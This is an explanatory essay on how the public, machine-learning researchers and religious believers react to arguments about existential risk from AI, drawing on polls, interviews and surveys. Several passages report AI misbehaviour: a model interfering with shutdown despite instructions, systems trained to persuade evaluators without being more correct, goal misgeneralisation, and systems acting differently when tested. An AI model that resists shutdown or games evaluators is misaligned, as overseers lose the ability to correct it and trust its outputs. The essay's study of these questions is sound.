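# Why people react so differently when they first hear about the risks of advanced AI

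## What people are told about AI risk, and what counts as alarm

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures in computing, raised the idea in some form long before the current technology existed, and since 2023 it has reached a much wider public. Some people are frightened when they first hear about it, while others laugh, shrug or start to argue. The difference may come from the person, how the argument was presented, or how friends and colleagues reacted. Studying this difference requires knowing what people were told and what counts as alarm.

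### The argument a newcomer hears

The usual argument starts from AI companies' efforts to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that ranks this problem among the most pressing in the world, gives a typical version in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. Systems that could do the work of engineers, managers and scientists would be worth so much that some company will try to build them for as long as the project looks feasible. To be useful over weeks or months, such a system would have to make long plans and adjust them when obstacles came up. In that sense it would have goals, though the word need not imply an inner life. We can say a self-driving car has the goal of reaching its destination, because that helps predict what the car will do.

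Developers cannot write goals directly into an AI system. They train it on very large amounts of data, reinforcing some outputs and discouraging others, and the resulting behaviour is sometimes not what they wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Researchers call a system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intend. Alignment is the work of preventing this.

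A misaligned coin collector does no harm, since somebody can switch it off and try again. The frightening part of the argument is that people may lose this option. A system can reach almost any long-term goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more money and computing power. A capable enough system might therefore resist shutdown or correction whatever its goal was, without any malice. There are already small-scale hints of this. In tests cited by 80,000 Hours, the research group Palisade Research found OpenAI's model o3 interfering with attempts to shut it down, sometimes despite an explicit instruction to allow them. The argument is that if systems like that also became better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, people might be unable to regain control.

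Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) breaks the same reasoning into six premises about what will happen by 2070. The premises are that (1) it will become possible and affordable to build powerful systems that act on their own plans; (2) there will be strong incentives to do so; (3) aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people in damaging ways; (5) this will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Because the conclusion depends on all six, two listeners can reject the argument for very different reasons. One may think that nobody will manage to build such systems, while the other expects them soon but also expects them to behave as intended.

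Specialists are divided in the same way. When Carlsmith asked a group of researchers to review the argument in 2021, their estimates of the probability of catastrophe ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Carlsmith's own estimate was 5% and later rose above 10%. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema, argues that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely. According to the essay, the scenario depends on dubious assumptions about how intelligence and technology develop, and neglects the physical limits on such a system and the many points at which researchers could intervene. Other critics expect future AI to remain a tool that humans control.

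The *International AI Safety Report* lists three conditions that would have to combine for a loss of control to happen: systems with sufficient abilities, a tendency to use those abilities harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Researchers have looked for early signs by testing, for example, whether systems can copy themselves or resist shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classes the results as evidence about single components, which falls short of evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

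Alongside the technical claims, newcomers often hear a claim about values. 80,000 Hours holds that even a 1% chance of extinction deserves to be taken very seriously. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that a 1% chance of eight billion deaths should count for as much as the certain death of 80 million people. A listener could accept all the technical claims, put the risk at 1%, and still reject that equivalence, perhaps because they distrust small probabilities that nobody can check.

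### One sentence from May 2023

Many studies of public reactions replace the long argument with a single sentence. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, published the *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that leaders of Meta had not signed.

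The Center had a social purpose as well as a scientific one. It thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and it wanted the signatures to make it common knowledge how many experts shared that concern.

The sentence contains no probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would happen, so it is easy to agree with and pollsters can use it without explanation. In June 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated from an online poll that 59% of US adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed. A month later, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed. These polls differ in method as well as population, so the comparison is loose. Rethink Priorities found the most disagreement among people aged 18 to 24, which fits the Harvard result,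 but it still estimated that a majority of that age group agreed, so youth cannot fully explain the low figure at Harvard.

It is also hard to tell what people mean when they disagree with the statement. Rethink Priorities' follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, sorted the reasons people gave for disagreeing. The most common, given by 36% of them, was that other problems mattered more. Only 23.4% said that AI would not cause extinction. Someone who rejects the statement because they think climate change should come first may still think it quite possible that AI will cause extinction.

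### Four parts of alarm

"Alarm" can mean four different things: the probability a person gives, the worry they feel, the priority they assign to the problem, and what they are willing to do or support. Suppose a woman puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% but loses no sleep over it. Her brother puts it at 1%, yet he wants the government to ban the research and writes to his representative about it. She is more alarmed than he is if alarm means probability, but less if it means willingness to act. Neither is necessarily confused. She may feel that nothing she does will make a difference, while he may think 1% is an outrageous risk for a few companies to take with everybody's life.

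Polls show the same separation between perceived risk and worry. In the June 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, a clear majority agreed with the statement, and the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 15%. Yet an estimated 68% of adults worried about AI "only a little bit" or less. The worry question was about AI's negative effects in daily life, so the two figures do not concern quite the same thing, but the gap is still wide. It remained in early 2025, when Rethink Priorities found that Americans on average agreed that AI poses significant danger, while more than half worried little or not at all.

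People can also think an AI catastrophe is likely without making it a top priority. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at the magazine The Argument, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from around the start of June 2026 in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). In the poll, 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. This doesn't show that voters "don't care", as the title says, because someone whose top two issues are the cost of living and health care may still care a good deal about a third.

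Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies to match. Others may favour strict rules for AI without thinking it is comparable to nuclear war.

Probability looks like the most exact of the four, but the number depends heavily on how the question is asked. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities offered respondents a scale in words, and an estimated 66% of US adults thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". Two months later it asked for percentages and got the median of 15%. Worry hardly changed between the two polls, so much of the difference probably came from the change of format rather than a sudden shift in opinion. The percentages were also spread too unevenly for any single figure to represent public opinion well. The average was 26%, the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of people would choose exactly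 zero.

### First hearings, and how researchers approximate them

Strictly, a first hearing is the first time a person encounters the argument as a serious claim and not as fiction. Clear examples are rare. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a US survey from June and July 2026, found that only 5% of adults had heard, read or seen nothing at all about AI. That question was about AI in general, though, and many people who know of chatbots may never have encountered the argument about extinction. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked 89 people at a Harvard talk about the argument itself. One had heard nothing of it before, but such a talk attracts people who know the subject.

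People have usually seen AI in films before they hear about its risks. PauseAI notes that AI in fiction tends to be evil or to long to be human, and that a hero outwits it in the end. Listeners may also remember many failed predictions of the end of the world. Someone who laughs at the argument may be laughing because it reminds them of a film or a failed prediction, and a researcher who records only the laugh cannot tell whether the argument itself caused it.

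PauseAI believes that most people first respond with ridicule, denial and disbelief, and feel fear only after long thought, but it gives no figures to support this. Its explanations, such as a bias towards expecting life to go on as normal, also assume that the danger is real and that calm is therefore a mistake. *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists* is by Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, and Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who works with people in AI safety. Both expect the worst from AI, and they admit that this affects which coping mechanisms they notice. A sceptic can likewise attribute alarm to films or anxious friends. Either explanation may be true of a particular person. But a person's reaction doesn't show whether the risk is real, because people can be calm about a real danger out of habit, or afraid of an imaginary one for reasons that seem excellent.

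Researchers are seldom present when someone first hears about AI risk, so some interview people later about how they came to the subject and what they made of it. Interviews let people give their reasons in their own words, including reasons a questionnaire would not have listed. But interviews rely on memory, and people's current views tend to affect how they remember their first reaction.

Others ask the same questions before and after an event, as Kestin and Soares did at Harvard in March 2026. This measures how each person's answers change soon after the event. But without a second audience that heard a different talk, nobody can tell which part of the evening caused the change, or whether answering the same questions twice contributed to it.

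Random assignment deals with that problem because chance decides who gets which message, so a difference between the groups larger than luck would allow must come from the message. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, assigned each participant one of four readings. Three were warnings: a summary of fears about alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as a baseline, was an ordinary magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), researchers gave participants different briefing packets and asked them questions before and after. Four of the packets varied the kind of AI system and whether the text described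 it in human terms, and a fifth, the "Doomsday" packet, collected articles about severe risks to society. A limitation of such experiments is that spending ten minutes with a stranger's text is not much like hearing the same thing from a sister or a pastor.

A recurring weakness in this research is that participants have often selected themselves. About 180 people came to the Harvard talk, which was about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Before the talk began, 93% of those 89 agreed with the 2023 statement, compared with 70% of US voters in the YouGov poll. Random assignment makes the groups within a study comparable, but if all the participants volunteered, the result is established only for volunteers.

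Participants may also give the answer they think the asker wants. Kestin and Soares concede that people who have just sat through a case for danger may feel pressure to report a higher risk, and that anonymous polling removes only part of that pressure. Participants in their study could tell which answer the asker preferred, since Nate Soares was the speaker and had co-written both the book and the survey. People who read articles about catastrophe and then see the same questions again can also guess which answer is wanted, even without a speaker.

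## Machine-learning researchers hearing the argument

Machine-learning researchers build AI systems that learn from data, so they have less need than most people to judge the argument by films they remember. They also have more at stake, because the argument implies that their own work is part of the danger. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, put the argument to 97 of them in one-to-one interviews. Some had already read about it, but for many of the others the interview was close to a first hearing.

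### Ninety-seven interviews

Gates found 92 of the researchers among people who submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and the other five through recommendations. About two thirds worked at universities, and 38 were doctoral students. Although 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, only 41% had heard of AI alignment. ChatGPT did not yet exist, and Gates's example of recent progress was GPT-3, a language model that could do some writing, coding and mathematics.

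After asking whether AI would ever be able to replace all current human jobs, Gates presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates asked the researchers to imagine an AI running a company. Its owners tell it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Training a system on those instructions requires turning them into mathematics, which researchers find hard to do for human values and intentions.

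The second argument was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting how they pursue their goals. This is an example of what alignment researchers call instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

The researchers disagreed about both arguments, and many also gave mixed responses themselves. Of the 95 who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point. At least 18 people therefore gave both answers in one conversation, whereas a questionnaire would have recorded only one.

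Some researchers who rejected the first argument expected engineers to solve the problem in the normal course of development. Others said that tests would catch dangerous behaviour before release, that designers would choose a safer objective, or that alignment did not have to be perfect. A few of these objections assume the point in dispute. For example, some researchers said that humans have alignment problems too, and that this roughly limits how bad a misaligned AI could be. That is reassuring only if the AI is not much more capable than a human. The objection about testing is harder to dismiss. The coin-collecting agent had learned the wrong goal in training, but researchers exposed the fault just by moving the coin. Whether tests would work as well on a far more capable system depends partly on whether it would behave the same way during a test as in use.

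The most common objection to the second argument was that nobody would design a loss function (the formula that scores an AI's behaviour in training) that created such an incentive. This only partly answers the argument, which is that the incentive would arise without anyone designing it. Other researchers expected people, or other AI systems, to monitor the AI and intervene.

Others objected more to the priority given to the problem than to the logic of the argument. Seventeen said they worried more about people misusing AI than about misaligned AI, and 11 thought advanced AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Many assumed that companies, governments or society were already taking care of the problem.

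Expectations about the future of AI also mattered. Researchers who accepted either argument were quite likely to think that AI of the kind Gates described would eventually arrive. The 22% who thought it never would most often said that they couldn't see current progress leading to it. Someone who thinks such a system will never exist has little reason to care whether it would resist being switched off. But this view was not always firm. Of the thirty people who said at some point that this kind of AI would not happen, nine also estimated when it might.

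Reactions also varied by speciality. Over 60% of those in reinforcement learning called the alignment argument valid, compared with less than half of those working on computer vision or language. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and it sometimes does so in a way its designer never intended. Researchers who have seen this happen may find the argument familiar. They also spend their time with others who have seen it, and the interviews cannot separate the influence of experience from that of colleagues. Some of the groups were very small.

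Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything during the conversation, and 24 (41%) said they had. But Gates added the question late and tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they were frustrated. If none of the other 39 researchers had changed their minds, the share would be 25%.

The follow-up is less open to this problem, because 95% of the researchers replied when Gates's team contacted them again five to six months later. Of those followed up, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said they had done something new at work as a result. But a "lasting effect" could mean anything from a new worry to a better-prepared objection, and there was no comparison group. Gates also hoped to interest researchers in safety work, and an organization that promotes the field's growth helped fund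 the analysis. One person, who knew what the study was about, sorted most of the answers into categories.

Even so, half is a high figure for a single conversation. Gates suspected that the interviewer's relationship with the interviewee mattered apart from the arguments, and thought it helped if the interviewer was friendly, knew the technical subject and had some standing among researchers. People who had never thought about when advanced AI might arrive seemed the most willing to revise their estimates. Gates believed that those with long careers had more settled views and would need a longer conversation.

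### Tools and agents

About two years later, Severin Field turned these objections into a survey. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 transcripts of Gates's interviews, then rewrote the most common as short statements for other experts to rate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports the results. "P(doom)" is popular shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and about 10% replied. The final sample of 111 was mostly academics, with some people from industry and a few AI safety researchers.

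Field found that people who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that we can always turn an AI off if it behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is generally overstated. They also wanted advanced AI sooner. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. Other respondents thought that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in advanced systems, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field calls this the "uncontrollable agent" view.

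The researchers surveyed do not divide neatly into two camps. In the sample as a whole, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Holding both views is sensible for someone who thinks the danger is real and that some colleagues exaggerate it. The clusters describe which opinions tend to occur together, and many individuals hold a mixture.

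Field also asked how well people knew several terms from the safety literature. The abstract reports that only 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and the rest knew a little. Respondents knew similarly little about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Many more, 47%, knew the alignment problem fairly well or well.

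The people least familiar with these ideas were also the least concerned. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

### Whether sceptics just need to read more

The evidence for this conclusion is fairly weak, though it will appeal to people who are worried about AI because it implies that those who disagree would change their minds if they read more. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity are associated with only around 5% of the variation in answers.

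The correlation also doesn't show whether the reading or the worry came first. Reading about instrumental convergence may make people worry, but worried people may also seek out the literature. Safety researchers read and worry about these risks as part of their job, and most of those in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported Field's own research. A small group who know all the terms and are strongly concerned could account for a good part of such a weak correlation.

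Gates's interviews also suggest that a person can find the argument for AI alignment convincing without knowing the literature. Researchers who had heard of alignment were only a little more likely to accept the argument than those who had not. Of the 55 who called it valid at some point, 30 had never heard of alignment before.

In Field's sample, the most concerned people were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts than the others. A sceptic could say that they fear AI because they don't know how it works. That claim would rest on the same kind of evidence as the claim that people are calm because they haven't read the safety papers, and it would have the same weaknesses.

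Field's experiment with the four readings is a better test because it assigned the readings at random. If lack of exposure were the main reason for scepticism, people who read a warning should have become more concerned than those who read an ordinary article about AI. Concern did rise slightly after the readings, but too little to distinguish from chance, and very different texts drew similar responses. Participants found the excerpt by Stuart Russell the most convincing of the four.

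That result counts against the idea that sceptics need only hear the case, but it is far from refuting it, because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each reading. If answers after the reading varied as much as answers before it, a difference between two groups would have had to be about 0.7 points on the five-point scale to be distinguishable from chance. Few texts that take under five minutes to read move experts that far. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but the groups were still small. A short excerpt can also do much less than a conversation in which the listener objects and gets an answer, which may partly explain why Gates's interviewees reported more change. It may also be easier to say that a conversation affected you than to give a different answer to the same question.

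Many of the reasons sceptics gave in Field's survey were technical. One respondent doubted that neural networks, the method behind nearly all current AI, could ever produce general intelligence. Another distinguished intelligence from autonomy, writing that language models have broad understanding but no motives or objectives of their own. Others objected to forecasts that extend a line on a graph. One noted that extending Moore's law, the long-running trend towards smaller transistors, would eventually produce transistors smaller than the smallest length that has any meaning in physics.

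Some of these objections last better than others. Claims about what language models lacked described the systems of the time, so anyone who relied on them has to check them again with each new generation. The objection to extrapolation doesn't depend on a particular model, but it counts more against confident dates than against the idea that a misaligned system would be dangerous whenever it arrived. Some respondents did expect large harms, but from companies using AI unethically or from slow damage such as fake news and growing inequality.

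### Pride, careers and what experts admit

Researchers differ from other audiences in their personal stake as well as their knowledge. Yoshua Bengio, who worked on neural networks for decades before he began warning about extinction, has tried to explain why it took him so long. In an interview quoted by PauseAI, he says it hurts a researcher's pride to accept that their life's work could put everyone in danger. "I didn't want to think too much about it", he says, adding that the same is probably true of others. His account carries weight because he knows the field from the inside and is admitting to something unflattering. But he is also looking back after changing his mind, and may now see avoidance where he once had what seemed good reasons. Even if pride does keep some researchers from examining the argument, we can't infer from that whether they would have accepted it.

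Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at USNW Canberra, has looked at the argument and remains calmer. Percentage predictions of doom are "absolutely unscientific", he says in *Doomsday tech*, a report by the news agency AFP that the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo carried in September 2026. We can check a forecaster's 10% chance of rain against hundreds of such days, but nobody can do this for human extinction. Abbass also says the situation is still controllable, and he wants government regulation that can keep up with the technology. His first point is a good reason to distrust precise numbers, but a probability that nobody can measure could also be large, so his calm depends on the claim about control. Nothing he says suggests wounded pride, and explaining every doubt as self-protection would mean ignoring his reasons.

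Professional pressure may also have affected what researchers said aloud. According to the computer scientist Jeff Clune, quoted by PauseAI, admitting to being worried was once almost dangerous for a career. A young researcher would then hear few colleagues express concern and might conclude that serious people had none. This is partly why the Center for AI Safety wanted prominent people to sign its 2023 statement.

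For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth, in which AI systems improve their successors at an ever faster pace. If self-protection were the main source of doubt, the strongest doubts should instead be found among those building the most advanced systems.

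This may be because company researchers see more advanced systems than academics do, or because they joined these companies already expecting AI to transform the world. They may also have a financial motive, as some sceptics say that frightening warnings make AI look powerful and worth a large investment. People can also doubt explosive growth without doubting catastrophe. Still, Field and colleagues give little support to the simple idea that people who build AI cannot bear to acknowledge its dangers.

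### Ten thousand invitations and one number

Interviews with 25 or even 97 people can show how researchers reason, but they cannot represent a field of many thousands. The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley organisation that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares, who adapted that question for their Harvard survey, report a median of 5% and an average of 16.2% from 1,321 answers. The average is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

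Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts how newspapers reported this as a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. But the question also covered a future in which people survive but lose power over their future. The survey had four questions of this kind, each worded differently, and one produced a median of 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording.

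AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). On the general question, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, while the average rose only to 18.3%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. The doubling may reflect a fairly small change, because people seem to choose from a few round numbers, and the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of them move up one step.

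AI Impacts emailed survey invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses. It analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It is hard to know which way the 90% who did not respond would have changed the result. Worried researchers may be keener to answer, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential. The survey probably also under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to invite.

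The wording had a far larger effect on another question. Researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, five years sooner than in the 2023 survey. Researchers asked instead about automating every occupation gave a date of 2098. The people who ran the survey do not know why these dates are 56 years apart. Differences of a few percentage points in estimates of extinction risk may therefore reflect the wording of the question rather than researchers' psychology.

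Researchers also disagreed about what to do, even when they assigned a high probability to catastrophe. Portfolio reports that, across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similar loss of power. Yet 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the following five years, and the same share preferred slower development. More researchers, 72%, wanted more work on AI safety. Like the public, researchers can take the danger seriously without putting it first. When the survey listed scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with the wrong goals. In a separate study of over 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question.

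Newer surveys are smaller and harder to compare. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 international AI experts, a broader group than machine-learning researchers, to rate 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance each of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. "Catastrophic" included a financial loss of over 100 billion dollars, which humanity would survive, so this result is less alarming than it sounds beside the AI Impacts figure.

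In October 2026 the security publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. The Romanian technology site Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that nearly four in ten wanted to slow the most advanced systems. Almost two thirds found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while nearly half still expected AI to have a good effect in the long run. Only 3.9% thought that AI able to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks was impossible. In 2022, 22% of Gates's interviewees said that advanced AI would never come. The samples and definitions differ too much for a precise comparison, but the objection that such AI will never exist seems to have lost most of its supporters, though researchers still disagree about the risks.

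Some of that disagreement tracks who works with whom. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a summary on a Swedish news site, reports that some thought the risk low and the evidence very weak, while others said that nobody knew enough to give a number. The highest estimates, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. They may have persuaded one another, or the university may happen to employ three people who were already inclined to think alike.

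## Churches and religious believers

Many religious people already have beliefs about how the world will end when they first hear that AI might end it. They may ask whether God would allow that, or whether the Bible predicted it, and the answer can make the warning either more or less frightening. They may hear that answer from a minister, together with people they know.

### Five beliefs about the end of the world

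In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) examined how such beliefs relate to people's views of present dangers. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then gave it to 1,409 Americans in a survey whose hypotheses and analysis they had registered in advance. The participants were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

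Earlier studies had mostly asked whether people thought the end of the world was near. Billet and colleagues measured five beliefs separately: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much influence the participant has over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad. Participants could therefore believe in both human and divine causes. Muslims, for example, had the highest average scores on both.

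*Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9% of participants in the main survey agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. These participants may not all expect human extinction. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Matthew Billet explains that some people mean extinction by "the end of the world", while others mean the collapse of civilization, its transformation into a utopia, or the destruction of the Earth by something like a comet. Pew Research Center asked a narrower question and found that 10% of US adults believed Jesus would definitely or probably return in their lifetime.

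Each participant then read about one kind of global risk, chosen at random from economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks. They rated how severe it was and how much of it they could tolerate, and said whether they would support three extreme actions against it: spending 10% of US gross domestic product on the problem, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order.

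Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that people who thought the end was near saw global risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. Those who thought humans would cause the end also saw the risks as more severe. People who thought God would cause it were less willing to support extreme action. According to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, people who felt they could influence the end were more willing to accept drastic government intervention.

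These results suggest that most people who expect the world to end soon don't give up on the future, and that their willingness to act depends more on who they think is in charge than on their belief that the end is near.

People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing tolerated more risk but, strangely, also gave more support to extreme action against it. Billet and colleagues found that neither religious fundamentalism nor conspiratorial thinking accounted for this. Billet told DW that people who believe they have a role in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that others find distressing. That explains their tolerance of risk but not their support for extreme action.

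The results may partly reflect which measures people were asked about. Someone who looks forward to a better world after this one might like the idea of overthrowing the social order whatever the threat was. A question about a more ordinary measure, such as mandatory safety tests for AI, could have given a different result. Similarly, people who expect God to bring about the end could oppose martial law and still want some other action taken.

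StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% in how much risk they would tolerate. These shares are fairly large for survey research, though they leave most of the variation unexplained. StudyFinds compares them with less than 6% for political conservatism, but that figure measures how well politics predicts end-of-world beliefs, not reactions to risk. The stronger evidence is that the beliefs still ranked near the top of the predictors when the researchers included political orientation, personal experience and community norms in the same model.

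The survey provides only indirect evidence about AI. About 280 people considered technological risks, an average of fewer than 50 from each religious group. The category also included disinformation, so someone could have rated it as severe because of fake news. The survey also can't establish causation. The researchers controlled for neuroticism and conservatism, but some other trait could still lead people both to expect the end of the world and to worry about global risks.

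The results also make it hard to predict how a particular religious group will react. Among the Christian groups, evangelicals scored highest on the beliefs that the end is near, that its causes are divine, and that it will be good. Belief that the end is near goes with more support for extreme action, while belief in divine causes goes with less. *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us*, a Nautilus interview with the historian Matthew Gabriele, covers why some past prophecies of doom led to constructive reform and others to violence. Torres (2017) notes that most believers wait passively for the end and only some treat it as a reason to act.

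### What pollsters asked American Christians

The best-known polls of American Christians about AI do not cover extinction. Barna Group surveyed 1,514 US adults in November 2025 for *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat*. Practising Christians were as likely as all adults to call AI a threat (57% of each group), but 66% of them said AI was improving their lives, 13 points more than among all adults.

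"Threat" could mean lost jobs, fake videos or the end of humanity, and many respondents probably had something mild in mind. Barna combined the question with another, about whether AI creates more problems than it solves, to identify people who saw AI as high risk. No more than 38% of any generation fell into that group, so at least a third of the adults who called AI a threat must have fallen outside it. Lakshya Jain reported a June 2026 poll in which another pollster asked US voters specifically about extinction, and 27% thought it likely.

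Barna also surveyed 442 Protestant pastors in December 2025, and 72% of them called AI a threat. Age is unlikely to explain why they were more worried than their congregations, since pastors tend to be older, and older people in Barna's survey were much less likely to see AI as high risk. But pastors may have a professional reason to worry, because AI might take over part of their job. The Believe Journal's *AI and the Church* cites another Barna finding, that nearly one in three US adults would trust spiritual advice from AI as much as advice from a pastor. Machine-learning researchers may have found it uncomfortable to think of their own work as dangerous, but pastors don't face that discomfort because other people are building AI.

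Lifeway Research, which belongs to the publishing arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, interviewed 1,003 Protestant pastors by phone in September 2025. Christianity Daily reports that 84% were concerned about errors in what AI produces, 81% about the difficulty of checking its sources, 76% about bias and 59% about plagiarism. A pastor who uses a chatbot to prepare a sermon could have all four concerns without having heard the argument that humans might lose control of advanced AI.

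In the same month, Lifeway Research surveyed 1,200 Protestants who attend services at least once a month. *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 61% agreed with the statement "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity." Agreement was 67% among those with evangelical beliefs and 55% among the rest. Lifeway defines people with evangelical beliefs as those who strongly agree with four statements about the authority of the Bible, spreading the faith and salvation through Jesus.

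A churchgoer who thinks AI will spread false teaching would agree with Lifeway's statement, even if they found the idea of AI killing anyone absurd. This alarm can be very strong. *The Divine AI*, a commentary from the Christian broadcaster Crawford Media Group, warns that AI in secular hands is meant to replace God with an artificial version, and calls this goal satanic. In its account, the disaster would be that humanity survives but loses its faith.

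Of these polls, a survey of 1,039 evangelicals by Infinity Concepts and Grey Matter Research comes closest to measuring a general fear of AI. The two companies report in Outreach Magazine's *Evangelicals View AI with Cautious Optimism, New Study Reveals* that about seven in ten were concerned about the future because of AI, and that about as many thought it dangerous. These figures don't show what the respondents thought would happen.

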